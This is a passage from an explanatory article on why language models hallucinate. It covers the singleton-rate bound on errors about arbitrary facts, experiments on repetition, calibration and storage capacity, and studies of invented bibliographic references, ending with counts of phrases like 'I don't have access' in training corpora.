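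A trained network may still have a large δ if it isn't flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment, or if training ends too soon. But the adjustment is very simple compared with what large networks learn. A small δ is also a weak requirement, because δ compares only two totals at a single threshold. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of 0 without having learned any facts. To estimate δ, one can sample training text and model output, compute the model's probability for each sample, and compare how often the probabilities in each group exceed the threshold.

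Calibration tests on real models support the same conclusion, although they usually measure something slightly different from δ. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated but became much less so after reinforcement learning.

### Birthdays with a singleton rate of 20 per cent

The arbitrary-facts theorem applies this result to questions that each have one correct answer, picked uniformly at random and independently of the other answers. In the training text, a question is sometimes followed by its correct answer and sometimes by "I don't know", and both count as valid. A question is a singleton if it appears with its answer exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples.

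With at least 99 per cent probability, every learning algorithm produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies between questions. The second term contains a 2 because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

The training text contains no information about the answer to a question it never answers, so the proof can treat that answer as chosen at random after training, when the set of answers the classifier accepts is already fixed. Accepting more dates for a person makes the classifier more likely to accept the true one, but it also makes it accept more false ones. These effects balance exactly, so its expected error on an unseen question is one half however many dates it accepts. This makes err_iiv at least about half the missing mass.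 The factor of 2 in the earlier theorem turns this into the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

For birthdays, |E| is 364. Suppose that 20 per cent of the training examples are singletons and that δ is 0. With a million examples, the bound is

0.200 − 0.005 − 0.118 = 0.077, or 7.7 per cent

With a billion examples, the third term shrinks from 0.118 to 0.005, and the bound rises to 18.9 per cent. The constants are the same in the preprint and in *Nature*. The theorem's second half describes a calibrated model whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, again with 99 per cent probability.

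| Training examples | Lowest possible error rate if δ = 0 | Highest error rate of the calibrated model in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no guarantee | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| 1 trillion | 19.4% | 19.9% |

The figure for a million examples is low because the proof allows for chance, not because a smaller corpus makes models more accurate. Below about 330,000 examples, that allowance exceeds the singleton rate and the theorem guarantees nothing. For very large corpora, the two limits are both close to 20 per cent. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of them. This is a good approximation for a large corpus, although the exact bound is always slightly lower.

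In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the calibrated model memorises every answer in the training text. For an unseen question, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training text does for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random.

The 20 per cent is an average over all questions, including easy ones about Einstein, weighted by how often each occurs in the training text. When this model gives a date for someone whose birthday it never saw, the date is wrong 364 times in 365.

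### Experiments that varied repetition and calibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination follows the singleton rate in practice. To control how often each fact appeared, they took entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, and repeated each entry a random number of times. They drew these numbers from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few very large ones. By changing the distribution's shape, they could make datasets in which most entries appeared many times or almost all appeared once.

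They then trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 entries drawn from these datasets. Each model generated 10,000 entries, and any that were not true counted as hallucinations. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

A hallucination rate of 50 per cent at a singleton rate of 100 per cent is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Bigram models also choose the year based only on the genre, so they can combine parts of two true entries into a false one. Some of their errors may come from this rather than from missing facts.

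To vary calibration separately, Miao and Kearns kept the dataset fixed and counted some of its entries twice in a trained model, which made the model overconfident about those entries. Doing this for 312 entries, about 6 per cent of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect disappeared when they counted every entry twice, because this left the proportions unchanged.

They also fine-tuned four small transformer models, the type of network used in modern chatbots, on 10,000 made-up biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Lower singleton rates again meant fewer hallucinations. Deliberate miscalibration gave mixed results:

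| Model | Extra repetition early in training | Extra repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | little or no change | fewer hallucinations |
| GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large | 8–10% fewer hallucinations | more hallucinations |

When Miao and Kearns repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times late in training, hallucination in T5-Small fell by about 40 per cent at a singleton rate of 27.65 per cent. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed at about its level before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly while hallucination stayed high. Miao and Kearns also report reductions in hallucination of up to 62 per cent with other settings, using 2.5 times the usual amount of computation. Repeating examples both early and late in training had little or no effect on any of the four models.

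Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 8–10 per cent reduction is probably the better guide to what the method could do for them. But that figure applies to free writing, in which the model chooses its own subjects. Miao and Kearns suggest that extra repetition works by making the model write more often about facts it has learned well. If so, it would do little for a user who asks about someone who doesn't appear in the training text. They also warn that the model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

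The experiments support the general relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination but do not confirm the formula's exact numbers. Miao and Kearns found that each effect's strength varied considerably between models and datasets, and they treated the bound as a qualitative guide. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

### How far the assumptions hold

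The bounds assume that nothing in the training text helps to predict a missing fact. This is nearly true of birthdays and less true of many other details. Kalai and Vempala note that a model could learn that a person eats the same lunch every day, and so hallucinate less. One fact can also imply another. If Alexa Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday, she has been there at least once. Kalai and Vempala accept that, because of such features of real text, the true minimum hallucination rate might be lower than their bound.

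The error rate also depends on what users ask. The arbitrary-facts theorem assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often that person appears in the training text. Users will see fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests if they ask mostly about celebrities, and more if they ask about their neighbours. A prompt with a false premise can cause still more errors. Kalai and Vempala give the example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion.

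By contrast, assuming error-free training text makes the result stronger, because real corpora contain mistakes that a model can repeat in addition to its errors about missing facts.

The assumption of calibration matters most, because a model can have a low loss and still rarely hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala show this with a model that outputs only the word "yay" 99 per cent of the time and otherwise writes like an ordinary language model, so it hallucinates less than 1 per cent of the time. Its loss is higher than the ordinary model's by at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits per document, which is very little for a long document. But the model is badly calibrated, and further training would soon correct this, since giving "yay" less probability would lower the loss.

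Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that miscalibration alone is not enough to avoid hallucination. They measure a model's innovation, the probability that it outputs statements that are not in its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's simplified world, a calibrated model has to innovate when many facts are missing from its training data, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Hallucination also requires innovation, because every statement in the training data is true. More training data alone cannot prevent hallucination in a model that still innovates. A miscalibrated model therefore avoids false statements only if it also stops making new ones, for instance by repeating what it has seen or by abstaining.

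Das and Srivastava also point out that this framework defines truth narrowly. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could contain it, and as a hallucination otherwise. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that never appears there counts as a hallucination. This matters little for birthdays and references if the source covers everyone of interest. It matters more for general knowledge, where a model may correctly infer a new fact from two others.

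All these results apply to a model that still matches its training distribution, which in practice means a base model. Post-training can change how often a model abstains and make it less calibrated, and the miscalibration term may then be large enough to cancel the bound.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala write in the introduction that hallucination can be reduced. They note that post-training does this but makes models less calibrated. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli made a stronger claim in 2024, arguing that every computable model must hallucinate and calling hallucination an innate limitation of large language models.

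Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. In their view, hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. This is a strong reply to any claim that every possible system must hallucinate, but the system they describe would leave most questions unanswered, and much of the dispute is about how many questions a system must answer.

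Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, makes this explicit for yes-or-no questions. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can correctly answer every question of certain kinds, such as whether a given program will ever stop. A system that must always answer yes or no will therefore sometimes be wrong. If it is allowed to abstain, it can avoid every error, but only by leaving some questions unanswered. For example, in a sufficiently rich theory of arithmetic, no program that always responds can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even though each of these statements has a definite answer within the theory.

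Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result, not an estimate of how often real models hallucinate. The result has little to do with birthdays, because a list of everyone's birthday would be finite and a program could look up any entry. Models get birthdays wrong because they lack the data or fail to store it, not because birthdays are uncomputable.

Kalai and Vempala assume a finite training corpus and facts with no structure, so a model can generate new correct statements only by luck. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that an algorithm can learn to generate new true statements from true examples alone, but their algorithm can exploit the structure of the possible languages and see any number of examples. Their result therefore doesn't show that hallucination is avoidable under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions.

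Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) studied the trade-off between avoiding invalid statements and covering all the valid ones. A model that abstains covers fewer of the valid statements, so their results are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' reply.

### Why this bound does not explain false references

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but Kalai and Vempala say that their bound does not explain them as it does invented birthdays. Researchers publish to be read, so an article's title usually appears in several places, such as the author's CV, a university web page, publication indexes and other articles' reference lists. Even a paper that nobody cites often appears more than once. Apart from very recent publications, few references should be singletons, so the singleton rate and therefore the bound should be near zero.

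*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* repeats the point and suggests that poor models may cause these errors. A database built from the same training text would reproduce publication titles more reliably than a neural network does. Kalai and Vempala had already suggested limited capacity as a cause. A network may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters must also store everything else the network has learned.

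The theorem about valid outputs allows for such failures. Suppose a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". In both cases it predicts from "out of" alone, so it cannot distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, even if the training text contains each of them a million times. A modern model uses far more context, but it may still fail to store or retrieve a title that appears repeatedly in its training text.

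The argument that few references appear only once in the training text (a low singleton rate) is based on how publishing works, and neither paper counts references in an actual corpus. The rate may be higher for obscure articles, or for details such as page numbers, which a CV or web page may leave out. If most references do appear several times, a model could in principle learn them from the training text alone, but whether it does depends on how many repetitions it needs.

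## How often a fact must be repeated before a model recalls it

Outsiders can rarely count how often a fact appeared in a commercial model's training text, because most developers keep that text private. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this problem by using their made-up biographies. Besides a date of birth, each person had a birthplace and a current city from a list of 800, a university from 200, a subject from 100 and an employer from 500. All were picked at random, so no attribute helps to predict another, and a model can get them right only by storing them. Together the attributes contain about 59 bits per person, including 16 for the date of birth.

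Each biography had one sentence per attribute, in random order. The researchers prepared 25 sentence templates for each attribute and held out five of them per person for testing. A model might be trained on a sentence saying that James Frida Zhu "is a native of Shanghai" and then have to complete a differently worded sentence about Zhu's birthplace, which it would fail to do if it had memorised only the exact wording.

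### What happens before a model can recall anyone

In every set-up, the loss stopped falling for a while before the models began to connect names with attributes. This plateau lasted longer when the data covered more people, which suggests that a model has to see several biographies of one person before it can detect that the attributes go with the name.

The network kept changing during the plateau, even though its loss stayed flat. Its attention mechanism brings in information from earlier tokens to predict the next one. To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of" correctly, the network has to use the name. Early in training, it gave more weight to the words that show what kind of attribute comes next than to the name, which is enough to produce a city but not necessarily the right one. Over the plateau, it gave increasing weight to the name.

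To test whether this change mattered, Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a model as it trained. They then trained a new model from scratch, but replaced its attention patterns with those of a saved copy. The new model had no plateau when the copy came from after the first model's plateau. The slow part was therefore learning which tokens to attend to, and the model learned individual facts more quickly after that.

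Real text mentions a few people very often and most people rarely. When the researchers made their data uneven in this way, the plateau shortened, but the model took longer to learn the rare people. It stored more in total when it trained on a small group of people first and then on everyone.

The models started making confident errors about people who weren't in the training data at the same point as they started recalling facts correctly, although they were less confident about these people than about those they had seen. One plausible explanation is that the network learns a general way of turning a name into attributes, which produces a result for any name.

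Models can also forget facts. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on biographies of new people, it lost much of what it had stored about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented this. In 2024, Chang and colleagues had found a milder form of forgetting in a large language model. Each encounter with a fact slightly raised the probability the model gave it, but the gain then faded until the next encounter. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore measures how recall changes with the number of encounters, rather than looking for a single encounter at which the model learns a fact.

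Repetition in a single form may not be enough either. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) further trained three models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 made-up people and on questions and answers about half of them. They then tested the models with questions about the other half. Models trained on biographies and questions mixed together scored over 38 percentage points higher than models trained on all the biographies first. Both groups had stored the biographies, but in the second group the question and the biography led to different internal representations, so the question often failed to bring up the stored fact.

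### Limited storage capacity

A model may also be too small to store everything in its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, Zucchet and colleagues' standard model, with 44 million parameters, could hold 88 million bits. The attributes of 64,000 people, one of the population sizes they used, take up only 3.8 million bits. So during the plateau, the model must have failed to recall people because it hadn't trained enough, not because it lacked space.

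Large models have a different ratio of storage capacity to training text. At two bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would hold 1.3 trillion bits, or less than a tenth of a bit for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. A hundred million references, at the 79 bits of the invented honeybee reference, would take up less than 1 per cent of that capacity. But the parameters also have to store what the model learns from the rest of the text, and training favours whatever lowers the loss most often. The two-bit figure comes from controlled experiments, so it is only a rough guide to a commercial model.

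Evidence from real text goes back to 2023, when Kandpal and colleagues showed that models answer questions much more accurately when many training documents mention the people or things asked about. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) repeated this kind of test with the small nanochat models, which were trained on a public corpus of 97 million web documents. They took 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, searched the corpus for documents that answered them, and found at least one for 66 per cent of the questions.

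On those questions, models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters gave the right answer from memory only 20 to 25 per cent of the time. They were more than twice as accurate when over 50 documents contained the answer as when one to five did. At least at this size, then, models often fail to recall an answer that was in their training text.

The smallest nanochat models, with 561 million parameters, answered under 1 per cent of the questions correctly however common the answer was. Gu and colleagues suggest that these models lack the capacity to memorise. But even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, they got only 2 to 3 per cent right, while the larger models got about half right. The smallest models apparently couldn't do the task, so their scores are weak evidence of what they had memorised.

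*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about size and tests references directly. The researchers asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked each field of every reference, and the researchers also scored whether the reference suited the topic. Compared with 301 ratings by human reviewers, the service never passed an invented reference as real, but it failed to recognize some real ones.

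Three versions of Meta's Llama model show the effect of size:

| Parameters | References fully verified | References not verified |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 18% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 13% |

The remaining references were mostly real publications with some wrong details. The larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median citation count was 2,419 for papers the 8-billion-parameter model recalled and 806 for those the largest model recalled.

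Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to 16 models of known size that predicts the quality of a model's references from its number of parameters and the number of publications on the topic. These two factors explain 60 per cent of the variation in quality. On this curve, multiplying the parameters by ten improves the references as much as multiplying the publications by more than a thousand. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout.

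The number of publications is an imperfect stand-in for repetition, because more publications on a topic also mean more separate references to learn. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that proving cause and effect would require training models on text in which the experimenters control how often each fact appears. Zucchet and colleagues did this with facts about made-up people, but nobody in these studies did it with references.

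Models at the bottom of the range repeat the same titles and surnames. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different years. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

### A hundred references from GPT-4.1

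An article's citation count roughly indicates how often its reference appears in training text. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, used this measure to study OpenAI's GPT-4.1 without search access. Niimi asked the model for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then checked all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no known paper.

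Niimi measured how close each reference was to the real one by using a small language model to convert both into lists of numbers, then comparing the lists. Identical references score 1. The score rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. On the fitted line, a paper with 100 citations scores about 0.53, one with 1,000 about 0.74 and one with 10,000 about 0.94.

A reference can score high and still contain serious errors. One reference to "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention" had the right title and first author but made-up co-authors, journal and page numbers, and it still scored 0.80.

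Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, analyses the same references in more detail and reports two thresholds. The first is about 90 citations, where an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores is steepest. Niimi interprets this as the point where the model starts to shift from making references up to recalling them. The second is 1,248 citations, the lowest count in a cluster of references with scores close to 1. Above it, according to Niimi, the model reproduces references almost word for word.

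The evidence for this upper threshold is weak. Niimi lists four typical errors, all in references to papers with more than 1,248 citations, including one with 19,612. A rough calculation from the average scores implies that 49 of the 100 references were to papers above the median of 818 citations, and that only 12 to 15 of these were completely correct. Near-perfect recall evidently becomes possible at around 1,250 citations, but it is not typical at that level.

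The study is also limited to one model, one subject and 100 references. Its 15 correct and 68 partly wrong references make 83 real papers, but the correlation uses 81. The prompt included an instruction to leave a field blank if unsure, although Niimi writes that the required output format effectively prevented the model from saying that it didn't know. The model may have left fields blank at least once, because one of the invented references has no volume or page numbers. But it had no obvious way to return fewer than five papers, so leaving out a whole reference was harder than leaving a field blank.

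### An invented reference taken apart

Niimi also asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently they bought something, how often they buy and how much they spend. One of the references it gave was entirely false, but most of its parts have a likely source:

| Field | What the model wrote | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| First two authors | P. Chitturi and B. Raghunathan | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who wrote a 2007 article on product design |
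| Other authors | R. Sciandra and J. Sikora | None identified |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", a 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal with almost exactly this name |
| Year, volume, number and pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | None identified |

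The model reproduced the surnames of two real coauthors, Chitturi and Raghunathan, but got both initials wrong. The generated title matches the first four words of the real one, then continues with ordinary business language. "Customer data" is a much more common phrase after "Using" than "iso-value curves", so a model that had stored only the start of the title would be likely to continue it this way.

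Niimi calls the numbers fictitious, but they fit together well. The journal published volume 9 in 2008 and volume 14 in 2013, which puts volume 12 at about 2010. The first article in the first issue of a volume would normally start on page 1. We would expect these numbers from a model that had learned how the journal numbers its volumes but had no actual article to cite.

Nobody can see which training documents contributed to this reference, so the sources in the table are inferred from matching words. The two matches with real articles are close enough to make coincidence unlikely.

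Models can also mix up details of very famous papers. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 produced a reference to a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with Goodfellow as first author and the journal of the 2020 article.

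More repetition doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of error, because the records that interfere with each other are all common. Niimi compares the error to one in Hopfield networks, an early model of memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into a false one, but presents this as an analogy, not a demonstrated mechanism. Smith and colleagues give a related explanation for facts a model fails to recall. They suggest that a network stores more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the patterns overlap and a faint one gets lost among the others. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

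### Which fields a model learns first

A reference contains several facts, and they don't all appear equally often. A blog post may give a paper's title and first author but is unlikely to give its page numbers. Niimi therefore checked seven fields separately in the 68 partly wrong references and calculated how strongly the accuracy of each field was related to the paper's citation count:

| Field | Correlation with the logarithm of citations |
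|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Journal | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

The title and first author became more accurate even at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations. This order fits the idea that a model learns the most repeated details first. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), which surveys earlier studies, also reports that the title is the most accurate field in references to real papers and that volume and page numbers are often wrong in every model.

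The year is an exception. Niimi infers that GPT-4.1 rarely recalls a particular paper's year and instead estimates when research on the topic was most active. This is plausible, since a topic narrows down the year just as it narrows down the journal.

A simpler explanation is that the wrong years came from the prompt, which specified recent papers and included an example record dated 2023. The four references in Niimi's list of typical errors all give 2023, although the real papers date from 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022. The model may have copied the example's year or picked one that would count as recent.

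Niimi's choice of references may also have hidden a link between how often a paper was cited and whether the model got its year right. The analysis left out the 15 completely correct references, all of which had the right year and many of which were highly cited. A highly cited paper could enter the analysis only if some field was wrong, often the year. In the earlier paper, Niimi had said that partly wrong references tended to have the correct first author, year and title.

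### Nine models and 108,000 references

In April 2026, Chen, Quan and colleagues published a much larger test in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked nine freely downloadable models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, for references on 50 topics in computer science. Each prompt requested 5, 10 or 15 references in one of eight citation styles, which made about 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in all. The models could not use search, and had to give each reference's title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI (a standard identifier for publications) in a fixed format.

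The researchers compared every field with OpenAlex, a public database of publications. When a reference didn't match completely, GPT-5.4-mini checked it again with a web search. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93 per cent of them.

The table shows the percentage of correct fields in responses to a prompt for 15 references. The last two columns compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

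| Field | Range over nine models | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3.4–13.3 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Title | 10.9–40.2 | 32.5 | 34.4 |
| Venue | 12.5–38.6 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| Year | 21.5–40.6 | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| DOI | 6.4–53.5 | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| Whole reference | 0.4–8.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

Authors were the least accurate field for every model. Citation style made no measurable difference, with error rates for any given field staying within 4 percentage points across the eight styles. A model that writes a false author list in one style therefore won't do better in another, as we would expect if it hasn't stored the names.

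The base and instruction-tuned versions had almost the same accuracy, which suggests that this model's errors come mainly from pretraining. With five references per prompt, the base version did better on authors, venue and year, by 4 to 6 percentage points, and worse on DOIs. The output format did not let the model decline to answer, so the comparison measured only recall and could not show whether instruction tuning had taught the model to abstain.

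When models were asked for more references, a larger share of them were wrong. The first two in a list were clearly more accurate than the rest, and the error rate hardly changed from the third onwards. Models probably start with the best-known papers on a topic and soon run out of papers they can recall.

Three of the nine models had extra training on step-by-step reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The 14-billion-parameter model with this training got 0.4 per cent of references completely correct, compared with 2.9 per cent for the ordinary version. At 32 billion parameters, the largest drop was in DOI accuracy, which was 18.8 per cent with the extra training and 53.5 per cent without it, while accuracy on authors was the same.

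The DOI results need caution. Chen and colleagues describe DOIs as one of the two weakest fields, yet their best model got more DOIs right than titles. Their method may explain this. If a reference had a DOI, the software looked it up first and compared the other fields with the article it found. A real DOI that belonged to a different article could count as correct, while the title and authors counted as wrong.

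### Probes and neurons

Chen and colleagues also examined what happens inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model with the most references that were entirely correct. As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers fed finished references back into the model and recorded these numbers. For each field of a reference, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers to predict whether the field is correct. They tested each probe on topics that were not in its training data.

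The measure of success is how often a probe gives a wrong field a higher error score than a correct one. Guessing achieves 0.5, and a perfect probe achieves 1. In Qwen, the probes achieved between 0.81 and 0.92 on their own fields, but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on other fields. A probe that could detect false authors was therefore almost useless for detecting false titles. In a second model, Mistral-Small-24B, probes also worked well on their own fields, and they carried over to other fields better than in Qwen.

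Errors in different fields thus seem to arise in partly separate ways, at least in Qwen. Each probe used the tokens of a field that was already complete, so the results don't show that the model can detect an error before making it. Some probes may also rely on superficial clues. The probe for years worked best at the second of 64 layers, where the network has done little processing, so it may mainly have learned which years are often wrong.

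The researchers then searched for individual neurons, the computing units within each layer, whose activity correlates with errors. Out of about 1.77 million, they selected between 30 and 224 for each field. They switched these neurons off or multiplied their activity by four, and had the model write new references. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. For each group of neurons, the table shows the percentage of correct entries in the corresponding field.

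| Field | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Switching off the selected neurons improved the accuracy of titles and authors by about 6 percentage points each, but barely changed DOIs and made years and venues worse. Each condition had only about 100 references, so 6 points is about six references. Switching off the author neurons also lowered title accuracy from 76.3 to 69.1 per cent.

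Raising the neurons' activity had a larger effect, but Chen and colleagues didn't try the same with random neurons. When they amplified the title neurons, accuracy collapsed in every other field too, and no author list was correct. That looks more like general damage than a specific mechanism for false titles. The selected neurons do influence errors, but switching them off still left over three-quarters of the author lists wrong, and it can't add a name that the network never stored.

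### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Niimi found that the first author is among the fields a model learns earliest, while Chen and colleagues found authors to be the weakest field. However, Niimi scored the first author and the co-authors separately, whereas Chen and colleagues scored the author list as a whole. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of getting each of six names right, independently of the others, it would get the whole list right only 53 per cent of the time.

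In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 7,581 named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. Of these, 97.1 per cent gave the correct journal and 95.8 per cent the correct year, but only 51.7 per cent gave the correct list of authors. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and invented the others.

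Repetition can explain this pattern. Articles usually cite earlier work by the first author's name and the year, and replace the other names with "et al." The first author's name therefore appears in many places where the co-authors' names do not.

Finding the right paper and describing it correctly are also partly separate abilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier about equally often, in 77.6 and 76.6 per cent of responses respectively. But Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7 per cent of these references, and Sonnet in only 28.7 per cent.

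The studies also disagree about years partly because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted correct years in all references, including those to papers that don't exist, and found that models got years right about as often as titles. Niimi looked only at partly wrong references and asked whether years become more accurate as papers become more famous. Models can get years right fairly often without doing better on more famous papers.

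The results of Topaz and colleagues are strong evidence that models learn at least some years. The year was right in 95.8 per cent of references with a working identifier, which are probably the ones a model has stored best. When a response had a real title but no working identifier, the year was right in 65 per cent of cases. Both figures are much higher than would be expected if models guessed a year to suit the topic. Niimi's result for years probably reflects the prompt and the selection of references more than what models store.

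### Why models still invent references that appear repeatedly

Kalai and Vempala's bound is close to zero for references because few of them appear only once in the training text. But the bound treats a fact as available to the model after a single appearance, and real models need many more. An article that nobody cites may appear more than once, but it would still fall in the group with one to five documents, which had the poorest recall in the test by Gu and colleagues. GPT-4.1's references improved fastest at around 90 citations. Citations are not the same as appearances in the training text, but 90 is so far above two that a great many articles could appear repeatedly in that text without the model being able to reproduce them.

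Details such as page numbers may also be singletons even when the title is not. The model then starts from a real title and fills in the rest from the patterns of similar references. This would produce the partly wrong references that made up 68 of Niimi's 100.

Newer models recall more facts correctly but still make errors. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked it for 20 relevant references for each, without search. When the model reasoned more before answering, the share of references that matched a real publication by title and first author rose from 78.3 to 84.8 per cent, and the share with correct details rose from 61.5 to 71.7 per cent.

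The model could name any papers in this test, and the researchers note that extra reasoning may have led it to choose more highly cited ones. When Topaz and colleagues asked the same model for the reference missing from a particular passage, it named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8 per cent of responses and got every field right in 48.1 per cent.

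## Why rare "I don't know" statements in training text weaken abstention

A base model can learn only from its training text when to abstain. People sometimes write "I don't know", but far less often than it is true. When they do write it, they are describing their own knowledge, which may differ greatly from what a model has stored.

### Why people seldom write that they don't know

Someone might ask on a web forum when a local dentist was born. Suppose a thousand people read the question, two know the date, and one of them posts it. The rest move on without replying. The page then contains one date and no "I don't know", although almost none of the readers knew the answer. If nobody knows the date, the question usually gets no reply, so the page gives a model no example of abstaining either.

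When editors of a reference work can't find a minor painter's birthday, they leave it out of the article without mentioning the gap. They do sometimes write that a date is unknown, mostly for historical figures, but this normally means someone has established that no record survives. Bibliographies contain even fewer admissions of ignorance. An author who can't remember an article's title looks it up or drops the article, so a number in a reference list is almost always followed by a reference.

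Counts of "I don't know" statements in training text are hard to find. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, searched two public pretraining corpora, the Pile and Dolma, and two sets of post-training data for OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish its training data. Šekrst wanted to trace where chatbots' statements about their own consciousness come from, so the search included "I don't have feelings" but not "I don't know". The closest phrase searched was "I don't have access", which a chatbot may use to decline a question about current events or private records. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

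| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example responses | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't have time" | 225.9 | 366.4 | 105.8 | 164.8 |
| "I don't have access" | 72.2 | 99.8 | 728.5 | 1,488.6 |
| "I don't have personal opinions" | 0.00 | 0.04 | 223.9 | 142.0 |
| "as an AI language model" | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664.1 | 4,907.2 |

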